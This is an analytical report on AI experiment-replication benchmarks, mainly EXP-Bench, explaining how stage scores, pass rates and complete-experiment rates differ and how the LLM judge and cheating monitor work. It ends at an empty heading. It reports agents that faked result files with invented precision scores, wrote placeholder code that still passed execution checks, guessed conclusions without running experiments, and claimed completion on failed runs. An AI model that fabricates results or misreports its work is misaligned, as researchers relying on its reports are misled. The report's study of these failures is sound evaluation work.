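# Stage Scores and Complete Experiments in Benchmarks of AI Experiment Replication

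## How experiment-replication benchmarks score an AI agent

In an experiment-replication benchmark, an AI system redoes a published experiment, and a grader compares its work with the original. Because the answer is known in advance, these benchmarks give a fairly concrete measure of how much empirical research AI can carry out. Several of them score the parts of an experiment separately from the whole, and the two scores can differ greatly.

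*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 461 tasks drawn from machine-learning papers. The best scores on single parts of an experiment, such as its design or its code, were 20 to 35%, but the best score on whole experiments, with every part correct and code that ran, was 0.5%. Reading the part scores as the share of experiments completed would therefore overstate that share by a factor of forty or more. The version presented at the ICLR conference (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) repeats both figures, which still describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

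### What the agent has to do

These benchmarks test an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a file editor. The model proposes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before proposing the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and determines when the run stops.

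An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold's effect can be large. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, with the same reasoning setting and the same 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an older research scaffold. EXP-Bench's results cover seven pairings of five models with two scaffolds, OpenHands and IterativeAgent.

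As an invented example, suppose a paper used the image dataset CIFAR-10 to test which of two optimizers, Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gives a neural network higher accuracy on new images. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training. The agent receives the paper's question, a rough description of the method and some code, but not the paper's answer. Its work then has four stages.

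In the design stage, the agent produces a plan for the next stage. It decides what to hold fixed (the dataset, the network and the length of training), what to vary (the optimizer) and what to measure (accuracy on images not used in training). It should also consider the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps. Adam and SGD usually need different learning rates, so a comparison at a single shared rate may favour whichever optimizer that rate suits.

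During implementation, the agent turns the plan into code: a training script that accepts either optimizer, a loop over learning rates and random seeds, a function that measures accuracy, and a few lines that write the results to a file. The code need not have run yet. During execution, the agent installs the libraries, downloads the images, starts the training runs and handles any crashes. If this succeeds, it has a file of accuracies. In the conclusion stage, it uses those accuracies to answer the question. For instance, it might conclude that SGD was slightly more accurate once each optimizer had its own learning rate.

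Each stage depends on the output of the one before it. If the plan omits the learning rates, the code may follow the plan faithfully and the runs may all finish, but an accurate reading of the results may still name the wrong optimizer. However, an agent can score well on a later stage after failing an earlier one. With two optimizers to choose from, an agent that trained nothing has an even chance of naming the right one. Kon and colleagues met this problem in practice. Some agents wrote plausible conclusions without a valid experiment, and some mock code counted as executable because it ran without error.

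### Criteria and judges

To grade a stage, benchmark makers usually break it into criteria, which are requirements that a grader can check separately, such as "the script trains the network with both optimizers". EXP-Bench has 12,737 criteria, about 28 per task. The grader checks each one against a reference solution. In EXP-Bench, this solution consists of the design, code and conclusion that the benchmark's makers took from the original paper and its code repository.

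A computer can check whether code runs by running it, but checking whether a plan names the right variables, or whether two differently written scripts do the same job, requires reading them. Human experts can do this, but Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, found that experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a whole paper. Most benchmarks of this kind therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the agent's work along with the reference solution or a list of criteria and returns a grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a survey and pair of case studies, lists EXP-Bench among the automatically verifiable tasks and describes its scoring as based on executable metrics and thresholds. This is slightly misleading, because the description fits only the execution stage, and a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) grades the other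 three.

Starace and colleagues compared their judge with human experts and obtained an F1 score of 0.83. F1 measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and it falls when the judge passes work the experts failed or fails work they passed. The judge is therefore usable, but it makes a fair number of errors on individual criteria. It can also give the same work different grades, so newer projects grade repeatedly. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) samples its judge three times for each attempt. It also hides the criteria from the agent, which would otherwise have an incentive to satisfy the wording of the list and neglect the experiment.

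### Three percentages that look alike

There are at least three ways to turn the criteria's grades into a percentage, and published tables do not always make clear which one a column uses.

One score is the mean fraction of criteria met within a stage. If the design of the optimizer experiment has five criteria and the agent's plan satisfies three, the plan earns 60%. The agent's design score is the average of these percentages over all tasks. This method gives partial credit for the criteria an agent meets, even when the stage as a whole is incomplete.

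The pass rate is a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion of the stage. An agent that meets three of five design criteria on every task has a mean fraction of 60% and a pass rate of zero. An agent with a mean fraction of 60% can have any pass rate from 0 to 60%.

The complete-experiment rate is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes every stage. It is a conjunctive metric, meaning that an attempt gets credit only if it meets all the conditions. A good design on one task and working code on another do not count as a complete experiment.

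EXP-Bench's main results table mixes average scores with pass rates. The judge grades design and implementation from 0 to 100 by the share of criteria met, but marks a conclusion only as correct or incorrect, and code either runs or does not. For o3-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, the table gives 18.4% for design and 21.0% for conclusion. The conclusion score means that the agent answered about one question in five correctly. The design score is an average, so it could come from perfect designs on a minority of tasks and nothing on the rest, or from designs that were all about one-fifth complete, in which case the agent never produced a usable plan.

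Even when all the scores are pass rates, the stage scores do not determine the complete-experiment rate. The table below shows two invented agents that each attempt the same five tasks once. For simplicity, an attempt earns either full marks or nothing on each stage.

| Task | Stages Agent A passes | Complete? | Stages Agent B passes | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | yes | design, conclusion | no |
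| 2 | all four | yes | design, implementation | no |
| 3 | none | no | implementation, execution | no |
| 4 | none | no | execution | no |
| 5 | none | no | conclusion | no |
| Score | 40% on every stage | 40% | 40% on every stage | 0% |

Both agents pass each stage on two of the five tasks, so their stage scores are identical, but Agent A finishes two experiments and Agent B finishes none. Agent B's record is plausible. On task 4 it wrote a script that runs but does the wrong thing, and on task 5 it guessed. A hypothetical Agent C could meet 40% of the design criteria and 40% of the implementation criteria on every task, get its code to run on two tasks, and answer two questions correctly. Its four stage scores would also be 40%, even though it completed no designs.

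Benchmarks also differ in what they count as complete. EXP-Bench requires full marks on design, implementation and conclusion, plus code that runs. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 93 tasks in fields from antenna design to robotics, requires a weighted score above 90% across all of a task's criteria. This rule is more lenient because an attempt can pass without full marks at every stage. For example, if the checks on the final result carried a fifth of the weight, an attempt that earned 60% on those checks and full marks on everything else would score 92% overall (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60%) and count as a full reproduction. Complete-experiment rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare without checking the threshold each one uses.

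### Why benchmark makers report both

Stage scores can hide a lot, but they distinguish between weak agents better than complete success does. In EXP-Bench, five of the seven pairings had a complete-experiment rate of zero, so they can't be ranked by that rate, while their design scores ranged from 0.1 to 20.6%. Starace and colleagues note that a list of criteria could consist solely of matching the paper's results, since that is what replication means. They added criteria for writing and running the code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

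Partial credit also helps developers locate faults, which a simple pass/fail score does not. On one optics task, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but only 41.9% for the stage that checks whether the results support the paper's claim. With these scores, a developer knows to look at how the agent set up the simulation or read its output, rather than at the software installation.

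An agent can earn a good deal of partial credit without doing the experiment. Kon and colleagues noticed that models in the OpenHands scaffold often earned high partial scores by writing plausible answers without running anything.

Complete success is the figure that matters to someone who wants to use the result. A researcher choosing an optimizer gains little from a comparison that is right in four respects out of five if the learning rate is wrong. The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test on 97 complete scientific workflows, in which the best configurations finished 20. Among 849 failed runs in one scaffold, 641 (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete.

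### Where EXP-Bench sits among other designs

How hard it is to complete an experiment depends heavily on what the agent starts with. Rerunning a paper's released code is at the easy end. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks of this kind, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it receives instructions for running the code and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for rebuilding the software environment. At the hardest, it has to install everything itself with only a README file as a guide. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question about the output correctly, so the headline figure includes no partial credit.

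Other benchmarks give the agent a paper and require it to rebuild the experiments from scratch. PaperBench, for example, bars the agent from using the authors' code.

EXP-Bench lies between these two. The agent works in the paper's code repository, after the benchmark's makers have removed ("masked") the scripts that carry out the experiment. It can build on the remaining code, such as data loaders and model definitions, but it has to plan the experiment, write the missing scripts, run them and interpret the results.

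CORE-Bench results suggest that all-or-nothing scoring does not by itself keep scores near zero. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. By June 2026, on a corrected version of those tasks, Nadgir and colleagues measured 100% for the best agent and 97.4% for the next four. However, CORE-Bench requires the agent to answer only about two questions per paper, and the code already exists. An EXP-Bench task has about 28 criteria, and the agent has to write part of the code before it can meet most of them.

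## How EXP-Bench builds its tasks and grades each stage

Writing the criteria for an EXP-Bench task by hand is slow. While developing their method, Kon and colleagues spent about two hours on each paper, reading it, checking its repository and verifying every task. They then automated most of the work with language models, which cost about $60 per paper and cut the human time to about 20 minutes.

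### From a paper to a set of tasks

Kon and colleagues chose 51 papers with public code from the 2024 machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They gave priority to papers that looked influential, judging by citations and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Popular code seems to have counted for more than citations, since all the repositories they list had more than 100 stars (endorsements from GitHub users), but several of the papers had fewer than five citations.

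A language model, o3-mini, turned each paper into research tasks. It searched the paper for its main findings, then went through the evaluation sections one subsection at a time, classifying each as either a description of the set-up or an experiment that could become a task. Papers often mention an important setting far from the experiment it affects, so the model searched the whole paper again, including the appendices, before finalizing each task. Each task had a research question, a description of the method and an expected outcome.

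The next step was to find the code that produced this outcome. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the extracted task and the complete repository, along with a terminal, a PDF reader and a web browser. It looked for the scripts that carried out the method and wrote instructions for running them. This is far easier than the tasks agents later attempt when tested on EXP-Bench, because the scripts already exist and the agent knows what they should produce. In a blog post, Kon and colleagues describe this step as a constrained search.

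The pipeline then ran the chosen scripts in a clean container (an isolated software environment) and compared the output with the results in the paper. If a run failed, the agent revised its choice of scripts and tried again. Some tasks had no matching code to run, so a person instead checked that each task's aim agreed with the paper.

Once the scripts worked, the agent traced their structure and listed the steps they performed in plain language. These steps became the criteria for grading implementation. The criteria therefore reflect the original programmers' choices, including ones that another competent researcher might have made differently.

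Finally, the pipeline listed the files to mask, such as the scripts and any README with instructions for running them. Each tested agent gets a fresh copy of the repository without these files.

Early versions of the pipeline produced flawed tasks. One question asked whether a forecasting method could achieve "around 34.64% lower MACs" (a count of arithmetic operations), which gave away the result. Another task required the agent to run a script that the mask had removed. In a third, the path to the masked file was wrong, which could have left the original solution for the agent to find. Kon and colleagues fixed these problems and report that later tasks rarely needed more than minor corrections.

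The finished benchmark has about nine tasks per paper. The criteria cover design, implementation and conclusion, but not execution.

### An example task

One task comes from the paper that introduced HEAL, a system for collaborative perception, in which several vehicles pool their sensor data to detect the objects around them. Combining the data requires each vehicle's position and the direction it is facing. The task is to test whether HEAL still detects objects well when this information is slightly wrong.

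The agent receives that question and a paragraph of instructions on the method. It should add random errors to each vehicle's position and heading, increase the errors in steps, and measure how quickly detection gets worse. Detection is scored by average precision, which rises when the system finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. The agent should also compare the system with others that have no protection against such errors.

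The agent also gets more detailed instructions for rebuilding the missing script. They specify position errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres and heading errors of the same values in degrees. The script must report average precision at three levels of strictness, offer a choice of methods for fusing the vehicles' data, and save the results to a file. The agent works in a container with four Nvidia A40 graphics processors and a nominal limit of 40 minutes.

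The mask removes a single script, `inference_w_noise.py`, which ran the experiment in the original repository. The rest of the reference solution is also hidden from the agent:

- a list of the experiment's variables. The dataset and the HEAL model stay constant. The position error, the heading error, the statistical distribution of the errors and the fusion method vary. Average precision is the outcome.
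- 14 implementation requirements, each with the line numbers of the original code it came from. They run from reading the command-line options and loading the trained model to saving the results.
- the expected outcome, which is that HEAL maintains state-of-the-art detection despite the errors, thanks to three features of its design.

Most of the variables in this task appear in the instructions, so naming them takes careful reading more than experimental judgement. The method paragraph also includes an instruction to discuss how HEAL's features "contribute to HEAL's robustness". This wording assumes that HEAL is robust, so an agent could give the expected answer without running anything.

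None of the 14 requirements in the reference solution covers comparing HEAL with other systems, which is necessary to show that it is state of the art. An agent that skipped the comparison could still earn full marks for implementation.

### How the grader assesses an attempt

The division into stages follows earlier work by the same group. *Curie* (2025), an agent framework that the group published with a benchmark of 46 computer-science tasks, divides rigorous experimentation into formulating hypotheses, designing experiments, running controlled trials and analysing results. EXP-Bench has ten times as many tasks and grades code-writing separately. It also expects agents to form hypotheses but does not grade them.

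EXP-Bench's grader applies five checks. The LLM judge makes the first four, and a separate program makes the fifth.

| Check | What the grader examines | Form of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor (M) | The log of the agent's run | Pass or fail |
| Design (D) | The agent's plan, against the list of variables | Percentage |
| Implementation (I) | The agent's code changes, against the list of requirements | Percentage |
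| Conclusion (C) | The agent's answer, against the expected outcome | Correct or incorrect |
| Execution (E) | A rerun of the agent's code in a fresh container | Pass or fail |

EXP-Bench's published code runs the agents and the judge as separate steps, so a researcher who distrusts o3-mini's grades can have another model grade the saved attempts without repeating the experiments.

The judge starts with a check for cheating, called the monitor. It reads the log to see whether the agent opened the research paper, used the version-control program Git to reach other versions of the repository, or presented faked data as results, including results copied from the repository. If the agent faked data, the judge also looks for a reason, such as a crash or a model's refusal on safety grounds.

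The HEAL task shows why this check matters. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet rebuilt the missing script fairly well, with the same purpose and a similar structure. But it wrote a second script that ran the evaluation and then created result files with made-up precision scores. The judge found these fixed values in the log, which someone reading only the main script could easily have missed, and failed the attempt.

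It is less clear how failing the monitor affects the other grades. Kon and colleagues say the judge grades design, implementation and conclusion once it has established the attempt's integrity. But some agents earned high partial scores without running the experiment, so their attempts must have either passed the monitor or kept their credit after failing it.

**Design.** The judge compares the agent's plan with the reference list of constant variables, independent variables (which the experimenter changes) and dependent variables (which the experimenter measures). The agent can write its plan in any format, and the judge picks out the variables.

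This is a narrow test of experimental design. It does not separately check, for example, whether the plan includes enough repeated runs to trust a small difference. It can also be strict about what it does cover. Kon and colleagues name two independent variables, position error and heading error, in their own prose summary of the HEAL experiment. The reference list has four, so their summary would probably lose marks.

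The paper defines the design score as the share of the design criteria that the agent met, but the judge's instructions are less specific. The judge must count the agent's items that match the reference and return "the percentage of correct items", which could mean a percentage of the reference list or of the agent's own list. An agent that named two of HEAL's seven variables and nothing else would score 29% under the first reading, which fits the paper's definition, and 100% under the second.

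**Implementation.** The judge reads a diff, a record of the lines the agent added, changed or deleted, and checks it against each requirement in turn. It can use the original scripts as a guide, but the agent's code doesn't have to match them. File and function names can differ if the code does what the requirement asks.

Even so, the judge has to make some fine distinctions. The original HEAL script uses four settings, pairing the two kinds of error so that 0.2 metres always goes with 0.2 degrees. The agent's version uses all sixteen combinations. The requirement is for code that sets up "each noise level combination", which either version could satisfy. The agent's version tests a slightly broader question and takes about four times as long to run.

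All requirements count equally. One of the 14 in the HEAL task is to save pictures of the detections from time to time. An agent that skipped only this step would score 93%, the same as one that skipped only loading the trained model, even though the pictures don't affect the answer and there would be no experiment without the model. This difference hardly matters in a partial score, but either omission would stop the attempt from counting as complete.

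**Conclusion.** The judge checks whether the agent's conclusion means the same as the expected outcome. It receives the agent's conclusion and design along with the reference versions, but not the agent's result files. A correct conclusion therefore gets credit whether it came from an experiment, general knowledge or a hint in the question.

**Execution.** A program applies the agent's code changes in a fresh container and checks that the code runs and produces the expected outputs. This catches code that worked only because of something the agent had installed or left in its own environment. It also catches simpler faults. For one of the 51 papers, on MogaNet, a convolutional network for images (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), some code failed because it tried to load a model called `moganet_tiny`, which the software library didn't recognize.

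The check on outputs can't be very demanding, since mock code sometimes passes it. It is also slow, so Kon and colleagues ran it on only some of the attempts, after discarding those that had failed the monitor. They checked between 56 and 420 attempts for each pairing of model and scaffold.

### Combining the grades

Because each grade can be misleading on its own, Kon and colleagues also report conjunctive metrics. They write these with a dot between the letters:

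- I·E requires an implementation that is both right for the task and able to run.
- C·D requires a correct conclusion together with a correct design.
- All requires full marks for design and implementation and a correct conclusion.
- All·E adds the requirement that the code runs. This is EXP-Bench's complete-experiment rate.

The case for I·E is easy to see in another of the benchmark's tasks. It asks the agent to build a small speech-recognition network that can tell recordings of "yes" from recordings of "no", with an error rate below 1%. The instructions call for three convolutional layers, which look for patterns across short stretches of sound, followed by a final linear layer. An agent running Amazon's Nova Pro wrote a network with a single linear layer, under a comment calling it a placeholder. Code like this can run without an error message, yet it can't do the job. A grade for execution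 alone could reward it, while I·E would not. (Kon and colleagues describe this network as correctly built, with differences only in the details, but the code they print doesn't support that.)

C·D serves a similar purpose for conclusions, because an agent that guesses the right answer gets no credit if it couldn't identify the experiment's variables. But C·D is a weaker safeguard than I·E because it doesn't require code. In the HEAL task, an agent could copy most of the variables from its instructions and infer the answer from the wording of the method.

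All·E closes much of this gap by also requiring working code. It still doesn't check that the conclusion came from that code. The execution program reruns the experiment, but the judge compares the conclusion only with the paper's answer, not with the rerun's output. An agent could write a sound experiment, run out of time before the code finished running, and guess the conclusion correctly. It would then get credit for a complete experiment unless the monitor treated the guess as fabrication.

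Kon and colleagues also argue that the combined metrics are more reliable because they varied much less than the conclusion and execution grades. Part of that difference is arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of attempts pass a test, the variance of the pass-or-fail grade is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 when 20% of attempts pass and about 0.02 when 2% do. Any test that nearly every attempt fails will therefore look stable by this measure, even a bad one. The better reason to use the combined metrics is that they rule out particular ways of earning credit without doing the work.

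The I·E percentages depend on how complete an implementation must be to count as "right for the task", which could mean full marks or something less. The results suggest that the threshold is high. With Nova Pro in the OpenHands scaffold, 26.8% of the checked attempts ran and the average implementation score was 19.5%, but I·E was zero. If I·E gave partial credit, it would almost certainly have been higher.

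The other is the number of attempts behind each percentage. The metrics that include execution count only the attempts that Kon and colleagues reran, while the others also count attempts that never reached that check. A percentage can therefore rise when a requirement is added, even though the number of successes can't. On reinforcement-learning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands scored 2.0% on All and 3.0% on All·E, which adds the execution requirement. Both figures are consistent with a single success, out of 51 tasks for All and out of the 33 that the execution program checked for All·E.

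## What EXP-Bench found in 2025

Kon and colleagues released their results on 30 May 2025 and revised the paper three days later. They tested five language models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Amazon's Nova Pro, and DeepSeek R1. The newest was about three months old when the results came out. All five ran in OpenHands, a scaffold for software development. Haiku and Nova Pro also ran in IterativeAgent, whose settings make a model less likely to stop early. Every agent had the same hardware and a soft limit of 40 minutes per task.

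The table gives the number of attempts that the execution program reran, followed by the scores as percentages. The design and implementation scores are averages with partial credit, and the other scores are pass rates. "All" leaves out the execution check, which "All·E" includes.

| Scaffold and model | Attempts rerun | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All | All·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
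| OpenHands, o3-mini | 420 | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 235 | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 56 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 237 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 140 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 111 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
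| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 215 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline range of 20 to 35% runs from the best design score, by Haiku, to the best implementation score, by Sonnet. Sonnet also did best on execution, and o3-mini did best on conclusions. No agent reached 20% on all four stages, and only nine of the 28 stage scores in the table are 20% or higher. Kon and colleagues describe the results more accurately in one version of the abstract, where they write that stage scores "occasionally reach 20-35%".

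The gap is still very large for a single agent. With o3-mini, the stage scores were 15 to 21% and the complete-experiment rate was 0.5%. (In their blog post, Kon and colleagues name only Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example beside the 0.5% figure, but that figure belongs to o3-mini.)

Changing the scaffold raised some stage scores and lowered others. Haiku's design score fell from 20.6% in OpenHands to 6.4% in IterativeAgent, and its conclusion score fell from 13.8% to 2.2%, but its code ran almost three times as often. Kon and colleagues attribute this to agents in OpenHands often stopping early with a plausible write-up, while those in IterativeAgent kept working but achieved less.

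Nova Pro's design score in IterativeAgent was only 0.1%. An agent can copy many of a task's variables from the instructions, so a score this low suggests that the agent rarely wrote down a plan, rather than that it wrote bad ones.

### Three complete experiments

o3-mini's complete-experiment rate of 0.5% corresponds to two of its 420 attempts, and Sonnet's 0.4% corresponds to one of 235. The other five pairings completed no experiments, so the total is three out of 1,414 attempts.

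Kon and colleagues rank the agents by complete-experiment rate and use the conclusion score to break ties. o3-mini comes first and Sonnet second, but o3-mini's two successes in 420 and Sonnet's one in 235 are practically the same rate. EXP-Bench also used o3-mini to judge every agent's design, code and conclusion. The results don't show that o3-mini favoured its own work, but a lead of one experiment is too small to rule that out.

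The paper also breaks the scores down into 17 research fields. It gives only percentages, but most fields have so few tasks that readers can work out the counts. The two complete experiments by o3-mini were in causality and generative models, and Sonnet's was in reinforcement learning. The other 14 fields had none.

By the same arithmetic, six of o3-mini's attempts and three of Sonnet's satisfied the judge on design, implementation and conclusion, whether or not the code ran. Six is 1.3% of the benchmark's 461 tasks, but the table lists 1.4%, which fits a total of about 430. So about 30 tasks seem to have gone ungraded, although Kon and colleagues describe the scores as averages over all 461.

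Only three of those nine attempts also passed the execution check. At least three others, all by o3-mini, failed it, one in computational biology and two in reinforcement learning, so the judge had given full marks to code that didn't run. The remaining three may also have failed, or may never have been checked. One of them was in the field that the paper calls applications, where the execution program reran only about 13 of Sonnet's 36 attempts.

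Two of DeepSeek R1's All scores conflict. Its score in the deep-learning field is 0.9%, which is one task out of about 112. That single success should give R1 about 0.2% overall, but the main table lists zero. One of the entries must be wrong, but R1 has no complete experiments in either case.

### Where the attempts failed

To see how each extra requirement lowers the score, Kon and colleagues applied the grader's tests cumulatively to the attempts that the execution program had checked. They began with the monitor, which checks for faked data and other forbidden shortcuts.

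| Tests that the attempt must pass | Share of attempts | Share kept from the row above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 20.6% | – | 291 |
| Monitor, design, conclusion | 3.7% | 18% | 52 |
| Monitor, design, conclusion, implementation | 0.4% | 11% | 5 or 6 |
| All of these and execution | 0.2% | 50% | 3 |

The numbers in the last column are based on the assumption that the percentages cover all 1,414 checked attempts. The final row supports this, since three out of 1,414 is 0.2%.

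Most attempts had already failed before the execution check. Only five or six remained, so even if all of their code had run, the complete-experiment rate would have risen only to 0.4%. Better software installation alone would therefore have made little difference to the rate for these agents.

The execution check comes last, so it can remove only attempts that have already passed every other check. The number it removes therefore doesn't show how hard it was to run the code. Across the seven pairings, code ran in 246 of the 1,414 attempts (17%). If the execution check came first, it would remove the other 83% and appear to be one of the hardest checks.

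In the main results, 56 of the 246 attempts with code that ran also had a correct implementation for the task (the I·E metric), and only three of those 56 were complete experiments. In this order, the last big loss comes from design and conclusions, whereas in the original order it comes from implementation. The cascade shows how few attempts passed every test, but the share lost at each step depends on the order of the tests, so it can't be used to rank the stages by difficulty.

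This order also shows that the two best agents failed differently. Sonnet produced 35 of the 56 working implementations, and o3-mini produced 12. Sonnet had fewer checked attempts, so its rate was about five times as high (14.9% against 2.9%). But only one of Sonnet's 35 became a complete experiment, compared with two of o3-mini's 12. Sonnet's much better programming added almost nothing to its complete-experiment rate because its designs and conclusions were, on average, slightly worse than o3-mini's.

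The monitor's figure of 20.6% is hard to explain. Kon and colleagues say that, before the execution check, they discarded the attempts that failed the monitor. If so, the cascade should start at 100%.

The 20.6% also cannot be the pass rate for all attempts, checked or not. Seven pairings attempting 461 tasks each would produce 3,227 attempts. If only attempts that passed the monitor went on to the execution check, at least 1,414 of them (44%) passed the monitor.

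The most likely explanation is that some attempts that failed the monitor's check were not discarded. The execution program checked 420 of o3-mini's attempts, nearly all of the roughly 430 that seem to have been graded. Either o3-mini almost never broke the monitor's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that models in OpenHands often skipped the experiment, or many attempts went on to the execution check after breaking them.

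Even if 20.6% is correct, the other four-fifths of the agents' attempts were not necessarily all dishonest. The judge's instructions for the monitor cover "any indication" that the agent did not produce its crucial data by running the intended experiment. So an agent that openly filled in placeholder numbers after a crash would fail, as would one that passed off invented numbers as real.

These problems affect the first row of the cascade and the share kept in the second row. They don't affect the complete-experiment rate, because the main table, which doesn't use the monitor, shows the same three successes.

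### High stage scores with nothing complete

The agents' performance varied widely across the fields that the overall averages combine. In a few fields, an agent scored far above its average on several stages but completed no experiments. The table below shows two such cases and two results from causality, all with OpenHands. The task counts are the smallest that fit the percentages.

| Field and model | Tasks | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All·E |
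|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 36.6 | 83.1 | 88.9 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Causality, o3-mini | 9 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Probabilistic methods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Physical models, o3-mini | 3 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

The gap between stage scores and complete experiments is clearest in causality, where all the tasks come from one paper on causal-learn, a Python library that infers cause and effect from data. Sonnet completed no experiments there, even though it met 83.1% of the implementation criteria, its code ran on eight of the nine tasks, and it reached the right conclusion on four.

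Some of Sonnet's attempts must have come close to complete success. Across nine tasks, its code ran successfully eight times and it reached the correct conclusion four times, so at least three attempts did both. Six attempts passed the stricter I·E test, which requires a working implementation that suits the task, so at least one of those also reached the correct conclusion.

The most likely obstacle was design. An average design score of 36.6% over nine tasks means that at most three designs were perfect, and possibly none. The design grade depends on matching a list of variables, so an attempt could fail at this stage because its plan left out a variable that its code handled properly.

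On the same nine tasks, o3-mini met about half as many implementation criteria as Sonnet and got its code to run on only two. Still, one of its attempts happened to succeed at every stage, so it completed one experiment and Sonnet completed none. One success in nine is weak evidence that o3-mini was better at causality experiments. But anyone choosing between these agents by their implementation and execution scores would have picked Sonnet.

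In the other two fields, the agents did poorly at different stages. On probabilistic methods, Sonnet's designs and code were nearly complete, and all the code that the program checked ran successfully, but none of its conclusions was correct. On physical models, o3-mini planned fairly well and answered two of the three questions correctly, but it met less than a quarter of the implementation criteria. Three tasks are too few to generalize about either field.

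The larger fields have the same gap, though it is smaller. In optimization, which has about 47 graded tasks, Sonnet's code ran in 52% of the attempts that the program checked, and 20% passed I·E, but none of its attempts earned full marks from the judge. No agent completed an experiment in deep learning, the largest field, which has about 112 tasks.

Reinforcement learning had the highest implementation scores of the larger fields apart from time series, at 48.2% for Sonnet and 41.4% for Haiku. Sonnet had only one fully correct attempt in reinforcement learning, and Haiku had none.

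### Cost and time

Sonnet was the most expensive agent, at an average of $10.15 per task, and o3-mini was the cheapest, at $0.55. These amounts cover the text that the agent's own model read and wrote, but not the graphics processors or any other language models that an experiment had to call.

| Scaffold and model | Average time (minutes) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 24.9 | $0.55 |
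| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.5 | $10.15 |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 17.8 | $1.09 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.2 | $0.68 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 32.2 | $1.55 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.2 | $2.82 |
| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 30.1 | $3.93 |

Kon and colleagues found little correlation between an agent's performance and its cost or running time. DeepSeek R1 took almost as long as Sonnet but scored far lower on every stage. Haiku and Nova Pro each cost about four times as much with IterativeAgent as with OpenHands, and both scored lower with IterativeAgent on design, implementation and conclusions.

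Only two of the seven pairings completed any experiments, so the comparison was unlikely to show a relationship between spending and complete experiments. Spending may have mattered for single stages, since the most expensive agent was also the best at writing code and getting it to run.

The comparison also can't show whether a given agent would do better with more time. Kon and colleagues' published code includes a sample command that appears to run one task under six time limits, the longest 32 times the shortest, but the paper reports results only for the 40-minute limit.

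Agents sometimes failed to comply with the time limit, and one run of Haiku in IterativeAgent lasted 403 minutes, about ten times the allowance. Such overruns were rare. In every pairing, at least three-quarters of the runs ended in under 39 minutes, so most attempts finished or gave up before reaching the limit. These times fit poorly with the paper's description of models in IterativeAgent as often using the full time and rarely stopping early. The median run in IterativeAgent lasted about 26 minutes, shorter than the median for Sonnet or R1 in OpenHands.

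The cost figures for Haiku in OpenHands also contain an error. According to the paper, a quarter of its runs cost at least $2.68 and half cost at least $0.42. The average must therefore be at least about $0.78, but the paper gives $0.68. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference between Haiku and Sonnet.

### No newer results

Kon and colleagues appear to have left the main table and the cascade unchanged in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, and to have added no models.

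As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of EXP-Bench with 2026 models. The complete-experiment rate of 0.5% is o3-mini's result from 2025, and the current rate is unknown but could be much higher. On *ARE-bench* (2026), a different test in which agents carry out single steps of researchers' ongoing projects, the strongest of seven models met every requirement on 66.2% of tasks.

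## How stage scores combine into a complete-experiment rate

o3-mini has stage scores of 15 to 21% but a complete-experiment rate of 0.5%. Much of this gap arises because an agent has to pass all four tests in one attempt, which happens less often than passing any single test, even if combining the tests doesn't make them harder. Multiplying the stage scores gives a rough estimate of the complete-experiment rate to expect from this effect alone. For EXP-Bench's two best agents, the estimate is close to or below the observed rate.

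### The product rule and the range around it

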